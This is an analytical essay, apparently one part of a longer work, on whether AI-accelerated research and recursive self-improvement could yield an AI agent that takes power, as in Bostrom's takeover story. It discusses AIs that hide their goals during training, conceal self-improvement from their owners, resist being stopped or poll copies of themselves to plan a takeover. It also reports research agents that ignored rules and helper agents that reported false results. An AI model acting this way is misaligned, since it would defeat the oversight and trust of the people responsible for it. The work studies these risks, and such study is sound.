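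Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they merge. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. That is useful, but a reviewer built from the same model that wrote the code may miss some of the same problems.

Replacing human checkers with AI ones makes a mistake, or a deliberate act, more likely to go unnoticed, but it does not require the agent doing the work to plan further ahead or understand people better.

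### How close is the crossover?

In Bostrom's illustrative model, progress at the crossover is twice as fast as outside effort alone would make it.

Anthropic uses a similar figure as a warning threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold in the company's safety policy is met if capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

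In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Less than three months later, METR challenged that assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's reviewers agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

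METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the wider findings of the 11-week review of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

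These numbers give a rough estimate of where development stood. If the earlier rate of progress is set at 1, the acceleration added 0.9, for a total of 1.9. If AI supplied 80% of the addition, it contributed about 0.72, or 38% of the total, which is short of the 50% crossover. With the same 80% share, AI would pass 50% at a speed-up of about 2.7, which is inside METR's interval.

The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. A speed-up of 1.4 would put AI's share at about 23%. METR cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later gain. On the other hand, Claude was already writing code during part of the earlier period, so AI may account for some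 of the baseline of 1.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it already has.

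A more basic problem with adding up contributions is that, as METR found, most of the progress came from people using AI as an assistant, and few contributions were fully autonomous. The calculation above suggests that Anthropic would fall back to about 1.2 times its old pace without its AI, but research might nearly stop without the people who choose the problems and judge the results. Bostrom's crossover counts what the system's own actions contribute, and it is hard to say how much of an engineer's work with Claude that includes. If it includes only what AI does without direction, the crossover was still far off in October 2026.

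Bostrom's stage ends when the AI becomes a better designer than its programmers, which also doesn't seem to have happened yet. Claude is much better than people at some bounded tasks. For example, Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring in advance.

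Choosing the next step in research is harder. Anthropic asked Claude models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

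Anthropic could therefore nearly double its speed with AIs that mostly carry out assigned work. The speed-up shows how much AI contributes, but is poor evidence that any AI is pursuing a long plan of its own.

### Does work on longer tasks create unneeded agency?

This stage may produce a good deal of agency even if it requires little. OpenAI reports that its researchers are giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants systems that can work coherently indefinitely.

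An AI trained on week-long tasks may receive its reward only at the end of the week. Training would then favor an AI that plans days ahead and returns to the task after interruptions. These habits might carry over to other situations, so an AI that had learned to finish projects despite obstacles might treat a person who wanted to stop it as another obstacle. If it also came to care about distant outcomes, it might hide this during training, as some later takeover scenarios suppose.

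Agents have already done substantial research with little direction. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. In 800 cumulative hours, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But the agents designed every experiment, which takes more planning than the minimum this stage requires.

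One reply is that companies can cut long tasks into short ones and check each piece. Suppose an agent gets a one-hour piece of work right 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get all eight pieces of an eight-hour task right only about 17% of the time. If a person checks each piece, catches 90% of the faulty ones and sends them back, the chance that the finished work is correct rises to about 82%, and the agent makes about ten attempts in all. If each check takes ten minutes, the person spends less than two hours on a task that would have taken her a whole day, and no single run of the agent has to last more than an hour.

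This works badly when the agent fails at the same piece every time, and some work, such as long debugging, is hard to divide. Someone also has to divide the work and check the results. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. According to a Russian report on the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions could take some teams more than half their working week.

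Companies therefore have a strong reason to check on agents less often and let them run longer, even though the research could proceed without longer runs. The danger would depend partly on how far ahead the AI is trained to look. Training on week-long tasks rewards an AI for looking a week ahead, and a week would be too short for a takeover that took years but long enough for one that took a few days.

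## Recursive self-improvement

An intelligence explosion, the second stage of Bostrom's story, could happen without any AI that plans years ahead or keeps the same goal from version to version. It would take an enormous amount of research, but research can be divided into jobs, and the system that does one job doesn't need to remember it afterward. For the takeover story to continue, though, self-improvement has to produce a single system with long-term goals, because covert preparation begins with one.

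### The improvement loop

Self-improvement repeats five steps: proposing a change to an AI system, such as a new way to choose its training data; running it, which may mean training a small model for an afternoon or a large one for months; judging whether the result is better than the old system; adopting the change if it is; and starting again. A person, an AI or an ordinary program can take any of these steps, and the same one need not take them all.

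| Step | Planning horizon | Goal persistence | Strategic modeling of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Short: the result of the next test. Longer if a change pays off only together with later ones | Low: a fresh copy can make the next proposal | None |
| Run it | Hours to months, until the run ends | Moderate: keeping to one experiment through crashes and delays | None |
| Judge the result | Short if a benchmark gives the score. Long if the judge must foresee how the new system will behave | The same standard must apply in every round, but a written rule can supply it | None if only performance counts |
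| Adopt the change | Short | Low, unless the old system cares what its replacement will aim for | None if adoption is automatic. Some if people must approve and the AI is trying to get a particular answer |
| Repeat | None beyond the next round | None for the AI: a script can restart the loop | None |

The self-improvement loop can run for a very long time even if nothing in it has a long-term aim. Mutation and natural selection have generated changes and kept the successful ones for billions of years, and they produced human intelligence without a plan.

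AI researchers have built loops like this on a small scale. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) surveys experiments including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify their own code. The program keeps new versions according to their scores on two coding benchmarks, and parts of the search process never change. Each agent rewrites itself, as in the classic story, but the benchmarks define what counts as better, and no agent has to remember why the versions are improving.

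Some forms of recursive self-improvement hardly involve an agent. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give the example of AI systems that create or select training data for the next generation of models, which they think is plausibly happening already.

### One system that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's seed AI takes all five steps by itself. If it does this for ends of its own, such as making a certain company as rich as possible over the next fifty years, then it does research now for the sake of profits decades away. Its planning horizon is therefore long from the first rewrite.

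The AI also has to be careful in a way that a hired researcher does not. It should reject a rewrite that made it a better engineer if the new version no longer cared about the company. A mother would likewise have good reason to refuse a pill that doubled her intelligence but left her indifferent to her children, since she would no longer look after them. A benchmark can measure whether the new version writes better code, but it is much harder to measure what that version will aim for in fifty years. Asking it would not settle the matter, because a version with a different aim might give the same answer.

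Goal persistence therefore has to hold through every rewrite, since any of them could alter the AI's goal. If the AI rewrites itself 50 times, and each rewrite has a 98% chance of leaving the goal intact, the survival formula gives only about a 36% chance that the goal survives them all. An AI that understood this might limit itself to changes that seemed unlikely to affect its goal, such as writing faster tools or getting more computing power. It might also improve itself slowly or stop. The kind of AI the takeover story needs may therefore be reluctant to take part in an intelligence explosion.

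How much the AI must model people at this stage depends on whether they approve of its self-improvement. It has no need to mislead its owners if they asked it to improve itself, but if they would stop it, it must hide the work, which in effect begins the covert preparation stage early.

### Many systems with bounded jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different source of the intelligence explosion. He argued that the most direct path is to automate AI research and development ("R&D automation"), and that agents which transform themselves have no natural role in this process. Separate systems could each provide a service, such as suggesting designs, writing code or running tests, and better versions of these services would speed up the next round of research. AI would produce better AI, but no single system would need to redesign itself.

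Companies already use one model to help make another. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the last phase of training for a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. They point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's abilities and risks does not mention this contribution.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research. They distinguish it from a single AI editing itself, because in a recursion a population of AIs designs the next generation. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, all working around the clock. Together they would provide as much research time as a million people. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would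 fit into a year.

The argument in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also depends on the total amount of research labor. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labor of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI labor is similar in size to human labor, the total will grow much faster than before. This holds whether the AI labor comes from a billion short jobs or from a single AI with a plan.

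These accounts also require very little strategic modeling by the AIs. The companies and governments that run the research are paying for faster progress, so the AIs don't need to hide it from them. People might still object to the speed, but the AIs would not have to predict this unless they had their own reason to prevent an interruption.

Companies today build models in a way that is closer to an AI helping to build its successor than to a machine editing itself. When a company trains a new model from scratch, it doesn't copy the old model's weights into the new one. Any goals the old model had can affect the new one only through what the old model contributed to the project, such as training data, code and tests.

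### When would progress accelerate?

More AI researchers don't guarantee accelerating progress, because discoveries may become harder to make. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) weigh the added research effort against this difficulty, supposing that AI could do all AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed. They call accelerating progress under these conditions a software intelligence explosion.

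They measure the returns to research by a number r, which is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means everything about an AI system except its hardware, and it doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking. If S is the level of software and E is all the research effort so far, then in suitable units

S = E^r

When AI does the research on fixed hardware, better software means more research per day, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S. In the same units, dE/dt = S, and the growth rate of software is

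(dS/dt) / S = r × S^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if r is greater than 1, and slows down if r is less than 1. If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially at a constant rate.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two copies. The table extends their example to four doublings. In one case each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before (r ≈ 0.63), and in the other, one and a half times as many (r ≈ 1.71).

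| Copies at work | Papers for the next doubling, r ≈ 0.63 | Time, in months | Papers for the next doubling, r ≈ 1.71 | Time, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Discoveries get harder in both cases. When each doubling needs three times as many papers, the extra copies can't keep up, and progress peters out. When it needs only one and a half times as many, the doublings come ever faster, and the equations reach infinity after eight months. Physical limits would slow real progress long before that. Genewein and colleagues expect such growth to follow an S-shaped curve, although nobody knows where it would start to flatten.

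Bostrom's illustrative model makes more optimistic assumptions about research than either case. Its recalcitrance falls as fast as capacity rises, so each doubling of capacity takes the same design effort and discoveries never get harder. That assumption accounts for much of the dramatic growth in his example.

The value of r is very uncertain. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI study that estimated it at 1.4 for image-recognition software, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. They first put r for AI software in general at about 1 to 4, then lowered this to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments and the AIs in this scenario would not. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, while at 2 it would take about 30% less time. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance of an explosion if AI can automate the research, hardware stays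 fixed and people do not prevent it.

Training time could also hold progress back, since a large model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that AIs could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run took two months and every later run took three-quarters as long as the one before, even an endless series of runs would take only eight months in total.

Even a fizzle could bring large changes. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Bostrom's recursive self-improvement stage ends when the AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, and a slowing process might also reach that level if it started fast enough.

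Like Bostrom's growth equations, these have no term for what the AIs are trying to do. In the example with the papers, the dates in the table would stay the same if each copy vanished after finishing one paper and a new copy replaced it.

### Why the loop does not yet sustain itself

Eth and Davidson describe what would happen after AI could do all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough today, when people still do much of it. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in outside inputs, such as more staff or more chips for training. It requires that

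(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better algorithms) > 1

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. By their figures, if better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality to a third, a company could use its existing computing power to train a model about 7 points better. They also estimate that tripling efficiency in this way has recently required about three times as much research effort. To keep progress going at the same rate, a 7-point gain would therefore have to triple research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase in research effort has been about 9% per point since companies began using coding agents. At that rate, a 7-point gain would slightly less than double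 research effort, and the rest of the increase would have to come from hiring more people and buying more chips.

The estimate of 9% comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, which are weak evidence for the reasons given earlier. The threshold of 15% is also sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of AI software as a whole grows threefold a year, but one estimate they list is tenfold. Changing only that number would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. On the other hand, OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. If research effort were growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23%. The calculation is more useful for identifying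 which numbers matter than for settling the answer. Cunningham and colleagues call it rough, but they think the feedback has been getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Several bottlenecks could keep recursive self-improvement weak. AI may help with some parts of research but not others, leaving a shortage of people with good judgment about what to try. Experiments also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its products and the rest for experiments. If better AI mainly produces more ideas to test, there may not be enough chips to test them.

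Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose the cost of training a model divides equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, total efficiency would only double. Efficiency could approach that limit very quickly, then stop improving unless AI began to improve the other process as well.

Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. Recursive self-improvement needs only the narrow one. AI could keep improving at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at work that is hard to grade. An automated test can measure a program's speed in a few minutes, but the quality of a political strategy may not be clear for years, and even then people may disagree about it. A narrow intelligence explosion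 could therefore produce an AI that is superhuman at engineering but ordinary at strategy, which makes Bostrom's assumption that strategic skill arrives with self-improvement less secure.

### Where research agents fail

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents do research that a computer can't grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

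The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Yet the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The proposing step went well at first, since the researchers found the agents' early ideas similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets, gave up on them too readily when they seemed to fail, and did not find better ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for would work, although it had more than 100 hours left.

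The agents had less trouble judging their results than acting on those judgments. Each agent could ask a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, to review it. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They could have started again with a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely did. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

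The agents also lost track of instructions over the six days. They acknowledged the rules about how long to explore and then ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, but this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

These were largely failures of goal persistence. The agents kept working, but their aim shifted from answering the question to describing honestly why they had not answered it. Open-ended research therefore seems to need more persistence than the simplest form of the improvement loop. But an agent would need that persistence only for the days or weeks that a project lasts, and a research manager, whether a person or another program, could supply some of it by deciding when to abandon an approach and handing the question to a new agent.

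Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, though their criticisms were severe enough that a blind review would probably not have changed the verdict. The researchers' own paper discloses that several of them had argued before the experiment that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. They could not test Anthropic's Fable 5, because the company deliberately limits its abilities in advanced AI research, and they plan to repeat the work with newer models.

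The result's importance for an intelligence explosion is less clear. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that faster AI progress may not depend on such open-ended research. Agents do much better when a computer can score each attempt, as the Claude agents did with Anthropic's problem of supervising a stronger model. The failures may slow the loop very little if most progress comes from thousands of small improvements that can be scored this way, but they could be the main obstacle if progress depends on someone noticing that a whole approach is wrong.

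### The explosion and the agent at the end

Much of the evidence that AI research could speed itself up until it produced superintelligence has no bearing on whether the result would be a single agent ready to carry out a takeover. If r, the returns to software research, turned out to be 2, software would improve explosively, but the final product could still be one system with a plan, a thousand research tools or a crowd of AIs with conflicting aims.

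For Bostrom's story to continue, the finished system must have an aim that reaches far enough ahead to make taking power worthwhile. An AI could have had this aim early on, in which case the aim must last through every redesign and every successor, including those designed by systems that did not share it. Or the aim could arise in the last system or shortly before it, in which case no earlier version needs to have had it. Either way, the system must be able to act on the aim as a unit, even if it consists of many copies.

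A self-rewriting AI needs a lot of agency if its long-term aim appears early, because that aim has to survive the whole process of self-improvement. If the aim appears only late in the process, the earlier systems only need to do good research, so a long series of short-sighted tools could build an AI that was not short-sighted.

People can lose control of a recursion without an AI scheming against them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that people who start a recursion at full speed will probably lose control of it. They compare managing one to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission over time. An institution can drift without any of its members planning it, as when a charity slowly comes to choose its projects by how much money they raise. Losing control this way could be a disaster for the people who started the recursion, but it would not produce the schemer that Bostrom's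 third stage requires.

### Why errors here are seldom fatal

An improvement loop can survive many mistakes. If 99 of every 100 proposals fail, the project tests them all and keeps the one that worked. Mistakes use up time and computing power, but a failed experiment doesn't expose a secret plan, and usually somebody can undo it. Eth and Davidson mention that AIs doing the research could restore earlier saved copies of themselves, so even a botched redesign need not be final. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, helper agents reported false results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

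Recursive self-improvement can preserve a mistake about what counts as an improvement. Suppose a project adopts every change that raises a model's score on a set of research tasks, and one in a hundred of these changes also makes the model slightly more willing to misreport its results in ways the score doesn't capture. After 300 adopted changes, the model will contain about three of this kind. Further rounds won't remove them, because every round uses the same score. If the models also write the tests for their successors, the tests may get worse at finding this fault as it becomes more common. The project keeps the old versions, but it won't restore one unless it has a reason to think something has gone wrong.

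Speed makes this harder to correct. When r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, five doublings take about ten weeks and improve the software 32-fold. A company that reviewed its tests every three months would hold its first review after all five doublings. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who lose control of a recursion cannot return to a safer configuration, however good their backups are, because they no longer decide which version runs.

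An AI with an aim of its own could make the same kind of mistake. If it scored its successors by research ability alone, it might replace itself with a much more capable system that did not share its aim. Its plan would then fail, even though every experiment had succeeded. Such an AI therefore needs to get a few choices right, above all the standard by which it picks a successor, more than it needs to do research without errors. That standard would have to cover what the successor will do once it is too capable for the older system to check.

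## Whether greater capability brings steadier pursuit of goals

Bostrom's covert stage begins with a system that already has a distant goal and sticks to it. He assumes that the system has this kind of agency when it finishes improving itself. One could defend the assumption with an argument like this:

1. Recursive self-improvement ends with a system that can do very long and difficult tasks of many kinds.
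2. A system that can do such tasks keeps steering toward its target, whatever gets in the way.
3. A system that steers this well has consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones would cost it things it wants.
4. A system with consistent preferences pursues the same distant goal in everything it does.

If greater capability brings steadier pursuit of goals, the system would pursue one distant goal, perhaps steadily enough to prepare a takeover in secret. The system would also need to model people strategically, which the argument does not cover.

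Premise 1 is false if the intelligence explosion is narrow and mostly improves work a computer can score. Even if premise 1 is true, the other three premises need support.

### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defended something close to premise 2 in a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. An AI "wants" an outcome in this sense if it achieves the outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Soares makes no claim about what, if anything, the AI feels.

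An AI organizing a conference may find that the venue floods, the main speaker cancels and the bank freezes a payment. If it took up a new aim after each setback, it would never hold the conference, so an AI that reliably succeeds must keep returning to the same aim. Soares therefore thinks today's AIs are bad at long tasks for much the same reason that they show few signs of wanting things.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of consistency that help make this claim precise. Outcome consistency measures whether an agent's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, and trajectory consistency measures whether it takes similar steps each time. An AI that wants something in Soares's sense reaches the same outcome by whatever steps the situation requires, so it has high outcome consistency but may have low trajectory consistency.

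The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fit Soares's claim too, since they failed partly because their aim shifted along the way.

An AI's goal only has to last as long as its task. An AI that organizes a conference could be indifferent to everything that happens after the conference ends. Several systems may also share the work of keeping a project on course. A company can recover from setbacks after the staff who started a project have left, and the separate AI services that Drexler proposed might finish a long project in the same way.

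Premise 2 is therefore plausible, but it implies only as much persistence as the AI's tasks require. Tasks lasting years would require a lot of persistence, and an AI trained on them would be much closer to the one in Bostrom's story.

### Do inconsistent preferences cost an agent anything?

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it likes better. It starts with an apple and pays for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple. It now has the fruit it started with and three cents less, so it is worse off by its own standards. If training removes habits that waste resources, it should remove preferences like these.

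Yudkowsky and others go further and expect a sufficiently optimized agent to behave as if it maximized expected utility, that is, as if it gave every outcome a number and picked the action with the highest probability-weighted average. The philosopher Christian Tarsney bases his analysis of power-seeking on agents of this kind, but in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) he is skeptical that the threat of sure losses justifies assuming that agents will behave this way.

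Elliott Thornley, whom Tarsney cites, gave a reason for doubt in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). Some agents have preferences that are incomplete rather than circular. For example, a woman may be unable to rank a job in Paris against a very different job in Tokyo, but prefer the Paris job to the same job at slightly lower pay. She might trade the Paris job for the Tokyo job, then trade that for the Paris job at lower pay. She can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Following this rule doesn't require her to rank Paris against Tokyo, so she doesn't have to become an expected-utility maximizer.

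Premise 3 is therefore right about circular preferences but doesn't establish that a capable agent must be able to rank everything.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested how consistent language models' preferences are by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. Circular preferences became rarer as models got larger, and their probability fell below 1% in the largest ones. A utility function, which gives each outcome a score, also predicted choices more accurately for larger models.

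*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats this kind of test on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average. But these were choices between descriptions, and the same preferences did not work as incentives in behavioral experiments. Consistency in a model's stated preferences therefore does not show that it will act on them.

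A model could also choose consistently within a fixed list without having a wider set of values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests this by varying a statement in steps and comparing each version with 30 other statements. If a model cares about curing diseases, for example, it should prefer curing a fatal disease to the other statements more often than it prefers curing a mild one. The models were less coherent than earlier work had suggested. Whether a model reasoned before answering mattered more than its size, and some smaller models may have been more coherent than the larger models that helped to train them.

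### What consistent preferences leave open

Even perfectly consistent preferences would not show that an AI had a distant goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), noting that any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can score entire histories of the world.

Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch, and its utility function assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches at every moment and 0 to all others. This robot maximizes expected utility perfectly. Nobody can trade it into a loss by its own standards, yet it isn't trying to bring about anything except its own twitching. The theorems about consistent preferences therefore cannot by themselves distinguish this robot from an AI that plans to take power.

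Arguments about consistent preferences can support the claim that more capable AIs pursue goals more steadily if one adds an assumption, such as that the AI cares about how the world turns out rather than which movements it makes. That assumption is reasonable for many AIs, since companies pay for results like working software and delivered goods. But the support then comes from facts about what people train AIs to do, and it doesn't establish how far ahead the AI looks. An AI that cared only about the next ten minutes could have perfectly consistent preferences.

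### The hot mess theory

The arguments so far are about what to expect of capable agents. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how existing AIs fail. An AI might fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, as in the takeover story, or by being a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal.

One of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He asked five people to rank 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explains an entity's behavior. The entities that the first group thought smarter tended to seem less coherent to the second.

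Smarter entities could be less coherent and still achieve more. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggested that the capability an entity effectively applies to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. A ten-person startup with a capability of 10 that uses 90% of it coherently applies 9, while a huge company with a capability of 1,000 that uses only 10% coherently applies 100. A takeover might therefore succeed despite a good deal of incoherence.

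### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues gave each model the same task many times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average response is from the correct one, and variance is how much its responses differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the error. For a set of tasks, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its responses are right on average but vary.

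A response to a multiple-choice question with options A to D can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If error is the squared distance from the correct response, any wrong answer has an error of 2.

| Responses over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
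| Each option a quarter of the time | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% of the time | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The measure is easy to misread. The model in the last row makes few mistakes and always makes the same one, but it has the highest error-incoherence in the table because its rare mistakes differ from its usual correct answer.

The table uses the Brier score, one of the measures the researchers tried. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use another measure, based on the probability a model gives each option. They report the same general pattern with both.

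### The experiments

The frontier models in the study were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The researchers also used Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes, to study the effect of size. They collected at least 30 samples per question in most experiments.

The study used multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. For each question, it put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each set. It also asked the frontier models for the probability that each option was correct, so that a model could express doubt instead of guessing.

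For programming, they ran the models 30 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and recorded which automated tests each solution passed. They also asked the models questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being shut down. The versions of these questions without answer options had no correct answer to measure bias against, so for those they measured only how much the responses differed in meaning.

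Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in all the frontier models and all the main tasks. This could be partly because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared a model's responses to the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer responses had much higher error-incoherence, although average accuracy was about the same in both halves. They found the same pattern in the software tasks when they compared runs with more and fewer actions.

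The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. On easy MMLU questions, Qwen3 models' errors became more coherent as the models got larger. On the hardest questions, the errors became less coherent with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Bias fell quickly with size at every difficulty, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. The errors of Google's Gemma 3 models also tended to become less coherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, but those of Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

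The researchers also built a toy goal-seeking AI by training small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface step by step. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In the blog post about their paper, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

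### Two ways to make errors steadier

Allowing a model more reasoning through its settings made errors slightly more coherent for every model except Sonnet 4. The finding about long reasoning instead compares samples in which a model happened to reason for more or less time than usual. Errors were less coherent in the longer samples, and this effect was much larger.

Averaging several responses helped far more. Hägele and colleagues sampled o4-mini's answer to each GPQA question 320 times and averaged the samples in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance start equal, averaging 32 responses reduces error-incoherence from 50% to about 3%.

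The researchers note that combining many attempts is impractical for many real-world actions, because an agent usually cannot undo one attempt and start again. But an AI can repeat its thinking before it acts. An AI planning a takeover could ask 32 copies of itself whether to trust a particular person, then follow the majority. It could do this for the few decisions that mattered most, even if voting would be too slow for thousands of routine messages. But voting would not correct a mistake that all the copies shared.

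### How much do errors reveal about goals?

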